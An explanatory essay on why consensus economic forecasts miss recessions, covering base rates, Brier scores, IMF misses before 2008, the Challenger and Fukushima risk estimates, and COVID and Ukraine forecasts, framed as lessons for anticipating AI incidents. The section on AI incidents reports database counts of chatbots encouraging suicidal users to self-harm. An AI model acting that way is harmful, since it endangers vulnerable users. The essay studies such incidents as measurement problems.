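# Why expert consensus misses downturns, and what that implies for anticipating AI incidents

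## What does it mean to say that forecasters missed a downturn?

Economic forecasters estimate growth, inflation and unemployment. Governments use these estimates to draw up budgets, and companies use them to decide whether to hire and build. The errors are largest around downturns, meaning sudden turns for the worse such as recessions, financial crises or major accidents. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, studied 63 countries between 1992 and 2014 and found that, as of April of the year before, forecasters had missed 148 of 153 recessions. Economists have several explanations for this, and forecasters may have missed some of these recessions only because rare events are hard to predict, even for a good forecaster. Experts now also estimate how likely artificial intelligence (AI) systems are to cause harm, with far less historical data than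 economists have. Whether they err in the same direction is hard to judge without a few concepts from economics and statistics.

### Who the forecasters are and how a consensus forms

Most professional forecasters work for banks, consultancies, universities or large companies. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, a regional arm of the US central bank, has polled them every quarter since 1990, when it took over a survey that began in 1968 (Clements, Rich and Tracy, *Surveys of Professionals*, 2022). Participants listed in its *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) include Morgan Stanley, Moody's Analytics, the University of Michigan and the Plastics Industry Association. Central banks also make forecasts, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes growth forecasts every April and October.

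How individual forecasters arrive at their numbers is mostly private. Clements and colleagues cite a special survey of the Philadelphia panel in which most respondents reported running a mathematical model and then adjusting the result by judgement. That adjustment could let habit and self-interest affect the published figure.

A consensus forecast is the average or median of the forecasts that a group of forecasters publishes. The best known comes from Consensus Economics, a London company that has polled forecasters every month since October 1989. According to Dovern and Weisser (2007), *Survey Expectations in G7-Countries*, the company collects answers for two weeks, publishes in the second week of the month, and takes the arithmetic mean of the answers. Each panellist forecasts the current calendar year and the next, so each year receives 24 consensus forecasts, the first in January of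 the preceding year and the last in its own December. For US output in 2009, the consensus began at about 3 percent growth in January 2008 and dropped month by month to a contraction of about 3 percent.

Dovern and Weisser note that pooled forecasts are usually more accurate than single ones because individual mistakes partly cancel. But they cancel only if the panellists make different mistakes. In October 2019, according to Consensus Economics' *Consensus Forecasts* (2019), the 28 members of the US panel forecast growth of 1.8 percent on average for 2020, with individual forecasts ranging from 1.3 to 2.3 percent. US output then fell in 2020, the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, so every panellist missed the downturn. It would be harsh to blame economists for not foreseeing a virus. Saying that they missed the downturn means that their forecasts were wrong, and leaves open whether they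 did a bad job.

### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

Once a forecast and an outcome each come down to a yes or a no, there are four possible results.

| | Output falls | Output grows |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecast of a fall** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Forecast of growth** | Miss | Correct all-clear |

A miss is an event that happened without anyone forecasting it, and a false alarm is a forecast event that did not happen. (An and colleagues label a miss a "type 1" error and a false alarm a "type 2" error. Readers who know statistics will expect the labels the other way round.)

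Whether forecasters missed a downturn depends partly on how a recession is defined, which headlines often leave out. An and colleagues count a recession whenever output fell over a calendar year, a simple rule that works the same way for all 63 countries. By that rule the United States had recessions in 2008 and 2009 but not in 2001, because output grew over 2001 as a whole, even though the usual American chronology places a recession in that year. The rule also ignores the size of the error, so a forecast of 0.1 percent growth counts as a miss if output falls 0.1 percent, while a forecast of a 0.5 percent fall counts as a hit even if output falls 5 percent.

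The other choice is the date of the forecast, and a claim that economists "missed" a recession means little without it. Forecasters may miss a recession in April of the year before but recognise it by the following October, when most of the damage has already been done.

The base rate is how often an event of a given kind has happened in the past. In the IMF study's data, it is 12 percent, or 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year). Because recessions are this rare, a forecaster can have high raw accuracy and still miss all of them. Somebody who forecast growth for every country in every year, without looking at any data, would have been right 88 percent of the time. The base rate also depends on which cases are included. Recessions come in clusters, and 40 of the 153 fall in 2009 alone, so the sample contains much less independent evidence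 than its size suggests.

### One number or a probability

Forecasters publish both point forecasts and probability forecasts. A point forecast is a single number for the expected outcome, such as growth of 2 percent. A probability forecast is the chance that something will happen, such as a 30 percent chance of recession. The Philadelphia Fed collects both from the same people. In its third-quarter survey of 2026, the median forecast for growth in the current quarter was an annual rate of 2.5 percent, and the average estimate of the chance that output would fall that quarter was 13.3 percent. Three months earlier, the figures for the same quarter were 2.2 percent and 25.1 percent. The estimated chance of a fall had almost halved, but someone following only the growth forecast would have seen little sign of this, because it rose by just three tenths of a point.

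A point forecast reduces a range of possible outcomes to one figure. Clements and colleagues point out that this figure may be the forecaster's mean, median or most likely outcome, and that the surveys give no instruction on which to report. Suppose an economist sees a 75 percent chance of 2.5 percent growth and a 25 percent chance of a 3 percent fall. The median and the most likely outcome are both 2.5 percent growth, and the mean is about 1.1 percent. All three are positive, so whichever one the economist publishes will count as a forecast of growth. If the recession comes, it will count as a miss, even though the economist thought there was a one in four chance of it.

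Some surveys therefore ask for a range as well. Econbrowser's blog post *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) covers a December 2026 poll of macroeconomists by the *Financial Times* and the University of Chicago's Booth School. The median forecast was continued growth. The post also gives the panel's average 10th and 90th percentiles, because the median alone doesn't show how large the risks are or in which direction they lie. Asked when the next recession would start, the economists most often answered 2029 or later. That summary can also mislead, because the most common answer need not be the view of a majority.

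### How to grade a probability

A single outcome can't show whether a probability forecast was right. If a forecaster gives a recession a 30 percent chance and it happens, the forecast may have been too low, or 30 percent may have been correct. We can distinguish these cases only by looking at many forecasts and checking their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For a well-calibrated forecaster, events given a 10 percent chance happen about one time in ten.

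Calibration alone is a weak test. A forecaster who answered "12 percent" for every country in every year of the IMF study would have been almost perfectly calibrated over the whole sample, but the forecasts would have been useless because they gave Greece in 2011 the same probability as China. A good forecaster also has to give higher probabilities to the cases where the event happens.

The Brier score measures both qualities in one number. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 30 percent forecast scores (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 if the event happens and (0 − 0.3)² = 0.09 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many forecasts.

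This is an example of a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The algebra is short. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but reports *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term does not depend on what the forecaster reports. The term before it is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so reporting anything other than one's true belief worsens the score on average. Someone who believes 30 percent and reports it expects a score of 0.21. If they report 10 percent to play safe, they expect 0.25.

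A scoring rule such as the Brier score encourages forecasters to report their true probabilities only if they care about their scores. Clements and colleagues observe that forecasters may have other aims, such as making sure that the outcome falls well inside the range they gave. If a bank economist's clients remember only the embarrassing forecasts, the economist has little reason to think about Brier scores.

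### Three explanations for the misses

An and colleagues sort the possible explanations into three groups. In the information explanations, forecasters cannot predict recessions because data arrive late, models handle extreme outcomes badly, or the shocks that cause recessions are unpredictable. In the incentive explanations, forecasters could do better but have reason not to try, because a lone false alarm would hurt their reputation more than a correct warning would help it. In the behavioural explanations, forecasters hold on to their earlier views and revise them too little at a time.

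The accounts are compatible, and each would show up as the same miss in the table above, but they call for different remedies. Anonymity might help an economist who already suspects a recession and prefers to keep quiet about it, whereas better data would not. The Philadelphia Fed publishes individual answers under code numbers, while Consensus Economics prints each US forecast beside the name of the firm that made it.

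### AI incidents and AI misuse

Broadly defined, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, includes both harms and near misses. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses a narrower definition, set out in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), which requires actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD classes near misses as AI hazards, along with anything else that could plausibly lead to an incident. A forecast of "fifty incidents next year" may therefore mean quite different things under the two definitions.

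One example of an incident is a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user to self-harm, or failing to discourage it. AI misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, as when a fraudster clones the voice of someone's relative to ask for money. Misuse that causes harm is also an incident under the OECD's definition, which explicitly covers intentional misuse.

Base rates are much harder to find for AI incidents than for recessions. National statistics offices measure output every quarter, but nobody measures AI harm in a comparable way. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw count of incidents combines how often people report them, how widely people use the systems, and how often a given amount of use ends in harm. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database for cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm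 or failing to discourage it, and found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that the two entries covered two cases and the 12 covered between 10,014 and 110,025, since some entries included many conversations. The increase was therefore sixfold if one counts entries and at least several-thousandfold if one counts estimated cases, and neither figure accounts for growth in the number of people using chatbots. An expert who wants to start from a base rate, as good recession forecasters can, first has to decide which of these numbers to use.

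### Failing to name an event, and rating it too unlikely

The complaint that forecasters missed a downturn conflates failing to predict that it would happen with giving it too low a probability.

Suppose two panels forecast the same 100 quarters, and output falls in 20 of them. Panel A puts the chance of a fall at 20 percent every quarter, and Panel B puts it at 5 percent. Both publish point forecasts of steady growth, which is reasonable because growth is much more likely. Both miss all 20 downturns and raise no false alarms, so their records on the two-by-two table are identical. But Panel A's probabilities were right on average, and a company that relied on them would have held a sensible reserve, while Panel B understated the risk by a factor of four. The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.16 for Panel A and about 0.18 for Panel B, but it can be calculated only if the panels were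 asked for probabilities.

Neither panel showed any skill at telling dangerous quarters from safe ones, which forecasters would need to identify a downturn in advance. Improving that skill requires information that distinguishes one quarter from the next, and such information may not exist. Correcting Panel B's understatement of the risk requires only checking its forecasts against the base rate. Studies that count missed recessions from point forecasts, as An and colleagues do, test whether forecasters identify downturns in advance. Testing whether forecasters rate downturns too unlikely requires their stated probabilities and enough outcomes to check them against, and both are still scarce for AI incidents.

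## How often do professional forecasters miss recessions?

The most complete count comes from An and colleagues, who compared the average Consensus Economics forecasts for 29 advanced and 34 emerging economies with actual growth. They used forecasts from April and October of both the preceding year and the year being forecast, and did the same for the IMF's forecasts. In the table, any consensus forecast below zero counts as a recession call.

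| Date of the consensus forecast | Recessions called, out of 153 | False alarms | Share of recessions called | Share of calls that proved right | Average overestimate of growth in recession years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, year before | 5 | 8 | 3% | 38% | 5.9 points |
| October, year before | 14 | 18 | 9% | 44% | 4.8 points |
| April, recession year | 84 | 27 | 55% | 76% | 2.0 points |
| October, recession year | 118 | 33 | 77% | 78% | 0.4 points |

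In April of the year before, the consensus predicted 13 recessions, and 5 of them happened. Those 5 were about one in thirty of the recessions that occurred. On average, the forecasts showed growth of about 3 percent for years in which output fell by nearly 3 percent. The average error was 4.7 percentage points in advanced economies and more than 7 in emerging ones. By comparison, the St. Louis Fed's *Professional Forecasters’ Past Performance and the 2025 Economic Outlook* reports an average error of 1 point in the consensus forecast for US growth.

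Most of the improvement comes between October and the following April, when the number of correct calls rises from 14 to 84. Loungani and Trehan (2002), in *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn*, point out that by April nearly every country has a settled growth figure for the previous year, and that by October forecasters have data for about half of the current year. An October call is therefore partly a report on what has already happened. Even with that data, the consensus missed 35 recessions, nearly a quarter of the total.

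The US forecasts for 2009, which fell from about 3 percent growth to a contraction of about 3 percent, show how late and gradual the adjustment can be. The Great Recession began in December 2007, according to a Bloomberg article on Magzter, so even the first of these forecasts came a month after the start. The average forecast then fell by about a quarter of a point a month, which An and colleagues describe as inching down, until it was close to the actual contraction of 2.8 percent.

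Sometimes a single event changes the consensus forecast. In January 1990 the consensus for US growth in 1991 was 2.5 percent, and Loungani and Trehan report that it stayed above 2 percent until Iraq invaded Kuwait that August. By the start of 1991, forecasters expected a modest recession.

### Private forecasters and the IMF

Bank and IMF economists have nearly identical forecasting records, although pressure from clients on one side and member governments on the other might lead them to err differently. In April of the year before, the IMF had forecast 6 of the 153 recessions, with 14 false alarms. By October of the recession year, it had forecast 113, with 27 false alarms. Its average overestimate of growth at the earliest date matches the consensus figure to two decimal places. Across all years, with or without a recession, the correlation between the two groups' errors is above 0.9.

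An and colleagues also tested whether the difference in accuracy between the consensus and the IMF was statistically significant in each country. For forecasts made in October of the year before, the consensus was more accurate in 47 of the 63 countries, but the difference was significant in only 14 of them. The IMF was more accurate in the other 16, and the difference was significant in 3. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office also judged the two about equally accurate, and found that both overpredict growth significantly during recessions.

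Most of that optimism disappears when all years are included. Celasun, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts, 2004–17*, found little bias in the IMF's short-term growth forecasts. The two findings are compatible because, if we look only at the worst years, the forecasts for them will have been too high even if forecasters are not optimistic in general.

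On his blog, Unassuming Economist (2012), Prakash Loungani, a co-author of the 2018 study, suggested that private and official forecasters' numbers are so close because the two groups may use each other's forecasts, and because in many countries both rely heavily on the government's. If he is right, a user learns little by comparing private and official forecasts.

### Before and after 2008

An and colleagues split their sample at the Great Recession, and forecasters look better in the later part. By April of the recession year, the consensus had predicted 25 of the 70 earlier recessions (36 percent) and 59 of the 83 later ones (71 percent). But the later group, labeled "post-Great Recession", covers 2008 to 2014 and so includes the Great Recession itself. Forty of its 83 cases fall in 2009, and by that April the world economy was already obviously in trouble, so the higher rate is weak evidence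 that forecasters had learned anything.

The five recessions that the consensus called by April of the year before almost certainly all date from 2010 to 2014. The consensus called none of the 70 recessions before 2008 that early. Ahir and Loungani, in *There Will Be Growth in the Spring*, found that it also called none of the 62 recessions in 2008 and 2009, even by September of the previous year. An and colleagues list 34 recession years from 2010 to 2014, and 19 of them came directly after another recession year in the same country. Greece's economy, for example, shrank every year from 2008 to 2013. It was much easier to predict in 2011 that it would keep shrinking than to predict in 2007 that it would start, so some or all of the five may be forecasts that an existing slump would continue.

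Forecasters also miss long recessions. Loungani and Trehan note that most recent recessions in industrial countries had lasted less than a year, so forecasters tended to predict a recovery for the following year. They were usually right, and for recovery years the forecast from the previous April was off by only 0.1 points on average, compared with 3.5 points for recession years. But in 1991, with Britain in recession, they kept expecting a normal 1992, and did not recognise until the middle of 1992 that the recession had entered a second year.

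### Other counts of the same failure

Loungani began this line of research with *How Accurate Are Private Sector Forecasts* (2000; journal version 2001). He examined consensus forecasts from 1989 to 1998 and called the record of failure to predict recessions "virtually unblemished". He later wrote on his blog that forecasters had predicted 2 of the 60 recessions of the 1990s a year in advance. In Loungani and Trehan's version of the data, which runs to the end of 1999, the only two successes are Russia and Ukraine in 1996. Neither case is on An and colleagues' list of recessions, which is why their count for the early years could fall to zero.

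Andrew Brigden, chief economist of the London firm Fathom Consulting, separately counted the IMF's forecasts, and the Bloomberg article on Magzter reports his count. The table lists it with the others.

| Source | Forecasts examined | Recessions | Called in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loungani and Trehan | Consensus, 63 countries, to 1999 | 72 | 2, by April of the year before |
| Unassuming Economist | Private forecasts, large economies, 2000s | 26 | 2, a year ahead |
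| Ahir and Loungani | Consensus, 2008 and 2009 | 62 | 0, by September of the year before |
| An and colleagues | Consensus, 63 countries, 1992 to 2014 | 153 | 5, by April of the year before |
| Fathom Consulting, on Magzter | IMF, since 1988 | 469 | 4, by spring of the year before |

The first four rows are not independent evidence, because Loungani worked on all of them and An and colleagues' sample contains many of the recessions in the other three. Brigden's count is an independent check, and it shows a worse record. The downturns the IMF correctly forecast included those in Equatorial Guinea, Papua New Guinea and Nauru, and BNN Bloomberg (2019) quotes Brigden as saying that the Fund had never forecast a recession in a developed economy more than a few months ahead. Even by the spring of the downturn year, the IMF was projecting only 111 downturns, fewer than a quarter of those that happened.

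Brigden's figures conflict with An and colleagues' table, in which the IMF forecast 6 recessions a year ahead in 63 countries alone, and had forecast more than half by April of the recession year. Brigden may have used different counting rules, such as leaving out the later years of a long slump, which would explain some of the gap. His count also seems to cover many small economies, for which data are often poor. In both counts, the IMF forecast fewer than 5 percent of recessions a year ahead.

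Economists at BNP Paribas also found, using the Philadelphia Fed's survey, that since 1968 US forecasters have made much larger errors in recessions than at other times, even when forecasting only the next quarter. Most of these errors were too optimistic.

Newer research measures forecast errors and doesn't repeat the full count of hits and misses. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) includes a comparison of seven institutions that forecast Austrian growth every autumn. All seven expected growth of about 1 percent for 2013, but output fell by 0.3 percent. An and colleagues, however, list no Austrian recession that year. The newer paper uses the latest revision of Austria's national accounts, so the most likely explanation is that statisticians have since revised slight growth to a slight decline. The forecasters seem to have missed a recession that appeared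 in the data only several years later. In about one in six of the recessions An and colleagues list, output fell by half a percent or less, so revisions could add or remove quite a few.

*Looking for Underlying Structure in WEO Forecasts* (Sholomytskyi, 2026) confirms that the IMF's forecasts for 29 economies from 1999 to 2023 were too optimistic about growth. The forecasts also understated how closely economies move together, and this error did not shrink over the period. That matters for predicting recessions because so many countries fall into them at once. *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds to assess recession risks in OECD countries* (Chalaux, Turner and Cassimon, 2025) describes a growing body of work that estimates the probability of a downturn instead of trying to predict its exact timing.

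### The recession of 2020 and the one that never came

Forecasters missed the Covid-19 recession of 2020, and may then have become too pessimistic. The BCG Henderson Institute (2024), a consultancy's research arm, recalls that after the pandemic struck, many observers predicted a "COVID depression" worse than 2008 and perhaps as bad as the 1930s.

The best-known false alarm came in mid-2022, when many economists all but promised an imminent US recession that still hadn't arrived more than two years later (Constable, 2025). The BCG Henderson Institute calls the "inevitable recession" of 2023 a spectacular forecasting failure. BNP Paribas's economists had cited forecasters' record of excessive optimism as a further reason to take the risks to growth seriously, which was sensible but turned out to be misleading.

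Morningstar's *Can Economists Help Investors Avoid Recessions?* finds ten recession forecasts in the Philadelphia Fed's survey. Eight corresponded to real recessions, but usually came after the recession had started. The other two, in 1988 and 2022, were false alarms. So when US forecasters as a group said that there was a recession, they were right about four times in five, much like the consensus in October of the recession year in An and colleagues' data.

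The 2022 recession warnings might not count as a false alarm under An and colleagues' calendar-year rule, because an economist who expected output to shrink for two quarters and then recover could well have forecast slightly positive growth for 2023.

The 2025 recession scare was shorter. After President Trump began raising tariffs, economists in The Wall Street Journal's quarterly survey shifted within three months to forecasting slower growth, higher inflation and a greater risk of recession. Several said that frequent changes in tariff policy had made their forecasts unusually uncertain. By the fourth quarter, the panel in the Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2025) expected growth of 1.9 percent for 2025. The St. Louis Fed's figures imply a consensus of about 2.1 percent at the start of the year, so ignoring the revisions in between would have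 made little difference. The World Bank's *Economic growth in 2025 has defied the gloomy expectations* describes a similar pattern worldwide, with the consensus moving from optimism to pessimism and back while activity held up. Gascon (2025) wrote for the St. Louis Fed that December that the year's forecasts had been "rather accurate".

Economist Writing Every Day's *How Good Were 2025 Forecasts?* lists a British recession that didn't happen as the biggest miss. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, had put its probability at 80 percent. One such case proves little about the markets' calibration.

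### Do forecasters never predict recessions?

The complaint that forecasters are too reluctant to call recessions holds for forecasts made the year before, but it weakens quickly after that. By October of the year being forecast, they were no longer too reluctant. The consensus had called 151 recessions and 153 took place, with 33 false alarms and 35 misses. A year and a half earlier, it had called only 13, with 8 false alarms and 148 misses.

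Forecasters rarely call a recession early, but their early calls carry some information. When the consensus forecast in April was for a recession the following year, one occurred 38 percent of the time, about three times the base rate of 12 percent. Thirteen calls are too few to make that a firm estimate. Most of the calls were still wrong, which may be one reason forecasters make so few.

An and colleagues play down the false alarms, writing that in many of them forecast growth was just below zero and actual growth just above. That fits the late false alarms, where growth beat the forecast by about 1.5 points on average. It doesn't fit those made the year before, where growth beat the April forecasts by 3.4 points and the October forecasts by 4.1 points.

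The alarm of 2022 shows that a large group of forecasters can come to predict a recession well before the data show one. Habit, caution or a lack of information may keep them from doing so in most years, but did not in 2022. However, they predicted it for the wrong year, and a panel that predicted recessions more often without choosing the years better would only replace misses with false alarms.

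### The consensus in late 2026

The same pattern of alarm and relief recurred in 2026. After war broke out in the Middle East, the IMF cut its forecast for global growth that year by only 0.2 points, to 3.1 percent, and said it would have raised the forecast without the war. US forecasters were more worried, and the Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) reported a higher risk of contraction in the second half of the year. Output instead grew at an annual rate of 4.2 percent in the third quarter, according to Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026), although consumer spending was flat over the latest two months of data.

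In the third-quarter survey, the Philadelphia Fed's panel expected annual growth of between 2.1 and 2.4 percent for every year from 2026 to 2029, and put the chance of a fall in output at 20 to 22 percent in each of the next four quarters. On 17 November, Chinn (2026), in *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth*, described the next survey's forecast as continued growth with a low probability of a contraction.

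That same week the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 8.6 percent, its twelfth-worst week since 1952 (Yardeni 2026, *ECONOMIC WEEK AHEAD*). The *Financial Times* and Booth School poll of macroeconomists, dated 30 November, after the fall, still had a median growth forecast similar to the Philadelphia panel's, according to Econbrowser. The economists said the most likely cause of the next recession was a collapse in spending on AI.

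Some forecasters disagree with the median. Pringle (2026), in *The seeds of the next recession are being sown*, reports that the forecasting firm Oxford Economics sees a "deep and painful" US recession ahead and thinks the economy is late in its cycle. Oxford Economics has an economist on the Philadelphia panel, whose forecast is included in that median.

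## Do experts also miss financial crises, accidents, pandemics and wars?

Economists can count missed recessions because statistics offices publish output figures for nearly every country. Nobody keeps a comparable count for financial crises, reactor accidents, pandemics or wars. Much of the evidence comes from inquiries that began after a disaster, which leave out the years when forecasters were right not to expect one. For recent epidemics and wars, websites have also recorded dated probability forecasts. This evidence is less complete than the recession counts, but some of it includes estimates of the same danger by people in different positions, which helps explain why forecasters miss disasters.

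### The IMF before 2008

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) examines what the Fund told its member governments from 2004 to 2007. Staff had not predicted the date or size of the crisis, so the evaluators asked whether they had noticed the weaknesses building up in the financial system and warned about them. The Fund did badly even on this test, which is easier than predicting the year of a recession.

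In April 2006, IMF staff wrote in the *World Economic Outlook*, the organization's main forecasting publication, that the world economy was in "an extraordinary purple patch". A year later, after US house prices had peaked, they forecast continued strong growth and judged that global risks had declined since September 2006. In August 2007, after some hedge funds and mortgage companies had failed, IMF management called the outlook "very favorable", and in the summer of 2008 it said the worst news was over. The US investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed that September.

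The Fund did no better on Iceland, whose banks had grown from about one year's national output in 2003 to almost ten times that. In the 2007 report, staff called the country's medium-term prospects "enviable". In August 2008 they issued one document that described the banking system as resilient and another that warned of severe financial strain.

Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, had described the danger in August 2005. He told a conference of central bankers that financial innovation could leave countries more exposed to turmoil, and that a loss of confidence could freeze lending between banks. The IMF posted the speech on its website but did not follow it up. The explanation the evaluators heard most often was that colleagues thought his scenario improbable.

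Fund staff repeatedly warned about a different crisis, in which investors would abandon the dollar because of the large US trade deficit, sending the currency down and interest rates up. When the actual crisis came, investors fled into the dollar and global interest rates fell to new lows. So the Fund missed the crisis that happened and gave something close to a false alarm about another, and simply worrying more would not have prevented either mistake.

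The record was better for emerging economies. In 2001, after a run of crises, the IMF began screening them for weaknesses. The screening based on September 2007 data rated every country that later asked for an IMF programme as medium or high risk. That result leaves out false alarms, and a list that flagged enough countries would catch every crisis. The IMF did not include advanced economies. Some senior staff told the evaluators that it would have been uncomfortable to inform those governments that they were on the list. In 2009 staff tried a new version on 2006 data, and it flagged the United States, Britain and Iceland, but its designers already knew which countries the crisis had hit.

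The evaluators blamed groupthink among macroeconomists, deference to the American and British authorities, models that largely left out finance, and departments that did not share what they knew. They did not think missing data was a core cause, because staff had ignored or misread available figures on credit growth and borrowing. Several senior staff said that strong dissent could "ruin one's career". These are recollections gathered after the event, and the evaluators concede that their ranking of the causes is subjective. Stronger evidence comes from the IMF unit that covered both Ireland and Britain, which raised the danger of an overheated property market for Irish banks but not for British ones. In its response, the IMF (2011) broadly endorsed the recommendations and repeated an earlier admission that it had not warned of the crisis early or pointedly enough.

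### The Space Shuttle

Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in January 1986, reported that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. The chance of losing two or more in that many flights would have been about 39 percent on the engineers' estimate and about one in a million on the managers'.

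Louis Ullian, the range safety officer at the launch site, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, a base rate of about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. Each Shuttle carried two such rockets, which roughly doubled the risk per flight. NASA officials replied that those figures came from unmanned flights, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They also treated earlier safe landings as evidence of safety, even though the rubber seals in the rockets had come back eroded, which the designers had never intended. A seal of the same type failed on Challenger.

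Estimates of the chance that the Shuttle's main engines would fail varied with the position of the person making them. An independent engineer consulting for NASA put it at 1 or 2 in 100, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre at 1 in 300, the manufacturer at 1 in 10,000 and NASA management at 1 in 100,000. Feynman suggested that managers either wanted to reassure the government that paid for the programme or believed their figure because they were badly out of touch with their engineers, but his evidence does not settle which.

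The engineers may have been too optimistic as well. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used 30 years of flights to recalculate the risk at each stage, and found that it barely fell over the first 25 flights and dropped substantially only after accidents had exposed its main causes. According to a collectSPACE news story, NASA's retrospective estimate was 1 in 9 for each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. At those odds, the chance of 24 safe flights before Challenger was only about 7 percent, so either NASA was very lucky or the retrospective estimate is too high.

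Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, estimate that the real risk just before the Challenger flight was about five times what a careful calculation would have given at the time, because such calculations cover only the failures that somebody has thought of. They estimate a gap of ten times for the early Soviet Soyuz rockets, three times for the American Atlas, and almost none for the Delta. The Delta's engineers had started from an older rocket, the Thor, and replaced the parts that proved unreliable, so they had already found most of the unexpected problems. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, add that the usual calculations describe a mature vehicle, and new ones fail much more often.

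### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear engineers calculate the risk of reactor core damage by listing the combinations of failures that could cause it, estimating how often each part fails, and adding up the probabilities of the combinations. The result depends heavily on whether the parts fail independently. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, gives the example of the Fukushima plant in Japan, which had 13 backup generators. If each had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing 12 in the same year would be about 1 in 100 billion. The tsunami of March 2011 disabled 12 at once. IMF growth forecasts have a similar weakness, because they understate how closely economies move together.

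Makers of three newer reactor types have claimed rates of core damage between about 1 in 1.4 million and 1 in 10 million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). A 1975 US government study estimated the rate at 1 in 20,000. The industry had accumulated about 15,000 reactor-years by the end of 2012, but researchers disagree about how many accidents to count over that period.

| Count | What it includes | Accidents | Observed rate per reactor-year |
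|---|---|---|---|
| Raju | Significant melting of fuel at any commercial reactor, with Fukushima's three units counted separately | 8 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Raju, alternative | The same, with Fukushima counted once | 6 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three Fukushima units | 5 | 1 in 3,000 |
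| Benjamin and colleagues | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, once each | 3 | 1 in 5,000 |

Raju argues for counting the Fukushima units separately because each adds its own operating years to the total. But one tsunami hit all three, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence. Wheatley and colleagues note that people also dispute whether Chernobyl belongs in the count. If the 1975 estimate had been right for the whole world, we would expect 0.75 accidents in 15,000 reactor-years. Counting Fukushima once and including Chernobyl gives three accidents, and three or more would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time. Without Chernobyl there are two, and two or more would occur by chance about 17 percent of the time. The record is therefore evidence against the 1975 estimate, but it is not conclusive.

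The claims of one in a million or less are much harder to defend. Raju finds that they don't fit the accident record, even with any reasonable allowance for improving safety, although the accidents happened in older designs than the ones the makers were selling.

Recent calculations for existing plants look more accurate. Wheatley and colleagues estimated the US rate of core damage from near misses, weighting each by the chance that it would have ended in core damage. They found that the rate dropped about a hundredfold after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Their recent figure is below 1 in 10,000, in line with current calculations. However, one of the four researchers works at a Swiss nuclear plant, and the weights come from the same kind of model that the study was checking. The researchers also acknowledge that their method may miss rare disasters beyond what a plant was designed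 to survive, such as Fukushima. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) avoids the argument about melted cores by counting accidents that cost more than 20 million dollars. By that measure, the rate per plant also fell significantly after Chernobyl, leaving roughly one accident a year worldwide.

### COVID-19 and the invasion of Ukraine

Forecasters gave explicit probabilities for both events before they happened. The COVID-19 figures come from superforecasters, generalists selected for their accuracy by psychologist Philip Tetlock's research project. The Ukraine figures combine forecasts from users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website.

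| Event | Date of forecast | Probability given |
|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization (WHO) reports more than 200,000 cases by 20 March 2020 | 20 February 2020 | 3% |
| Same event | 13 March 2020 | 13% |
| Russia invades Ukraine in 2022 | 12 December 2021 | 35% |
| Same event | 18 January 2022 | 52% |
| Same event | 12 February 2022 | 65% |
| Same event | 19 February 2022 | 75% |

Both events happened. Good Judgment Open (2020), another public forecasting site, settled its version of the COVID-19 question at more than 200,000 cases. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022.

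*It's the ignorance, stupid*, a blog post from Cambridge's Winton Centre, which studies risk communication, treats the 3 percent forecast as a lesson in overconfidence and notes that the forecasters saw no reason to change it two weeks later. By 12 March the WHO had counted 125,288 cases, according to Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020), so growth of 6 percent a day was enough to pass 200,000 by the forecast's deadline. The superforecasters still put 86 percent on a total between 100,000 and 200,000. Investors did no better, since the stock market reached a record high that February and did not plunge until mid-March, as Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* points out. The 3 percent estimate may have been reasonable in February, but the forecasters should have revised it as the virus spread.

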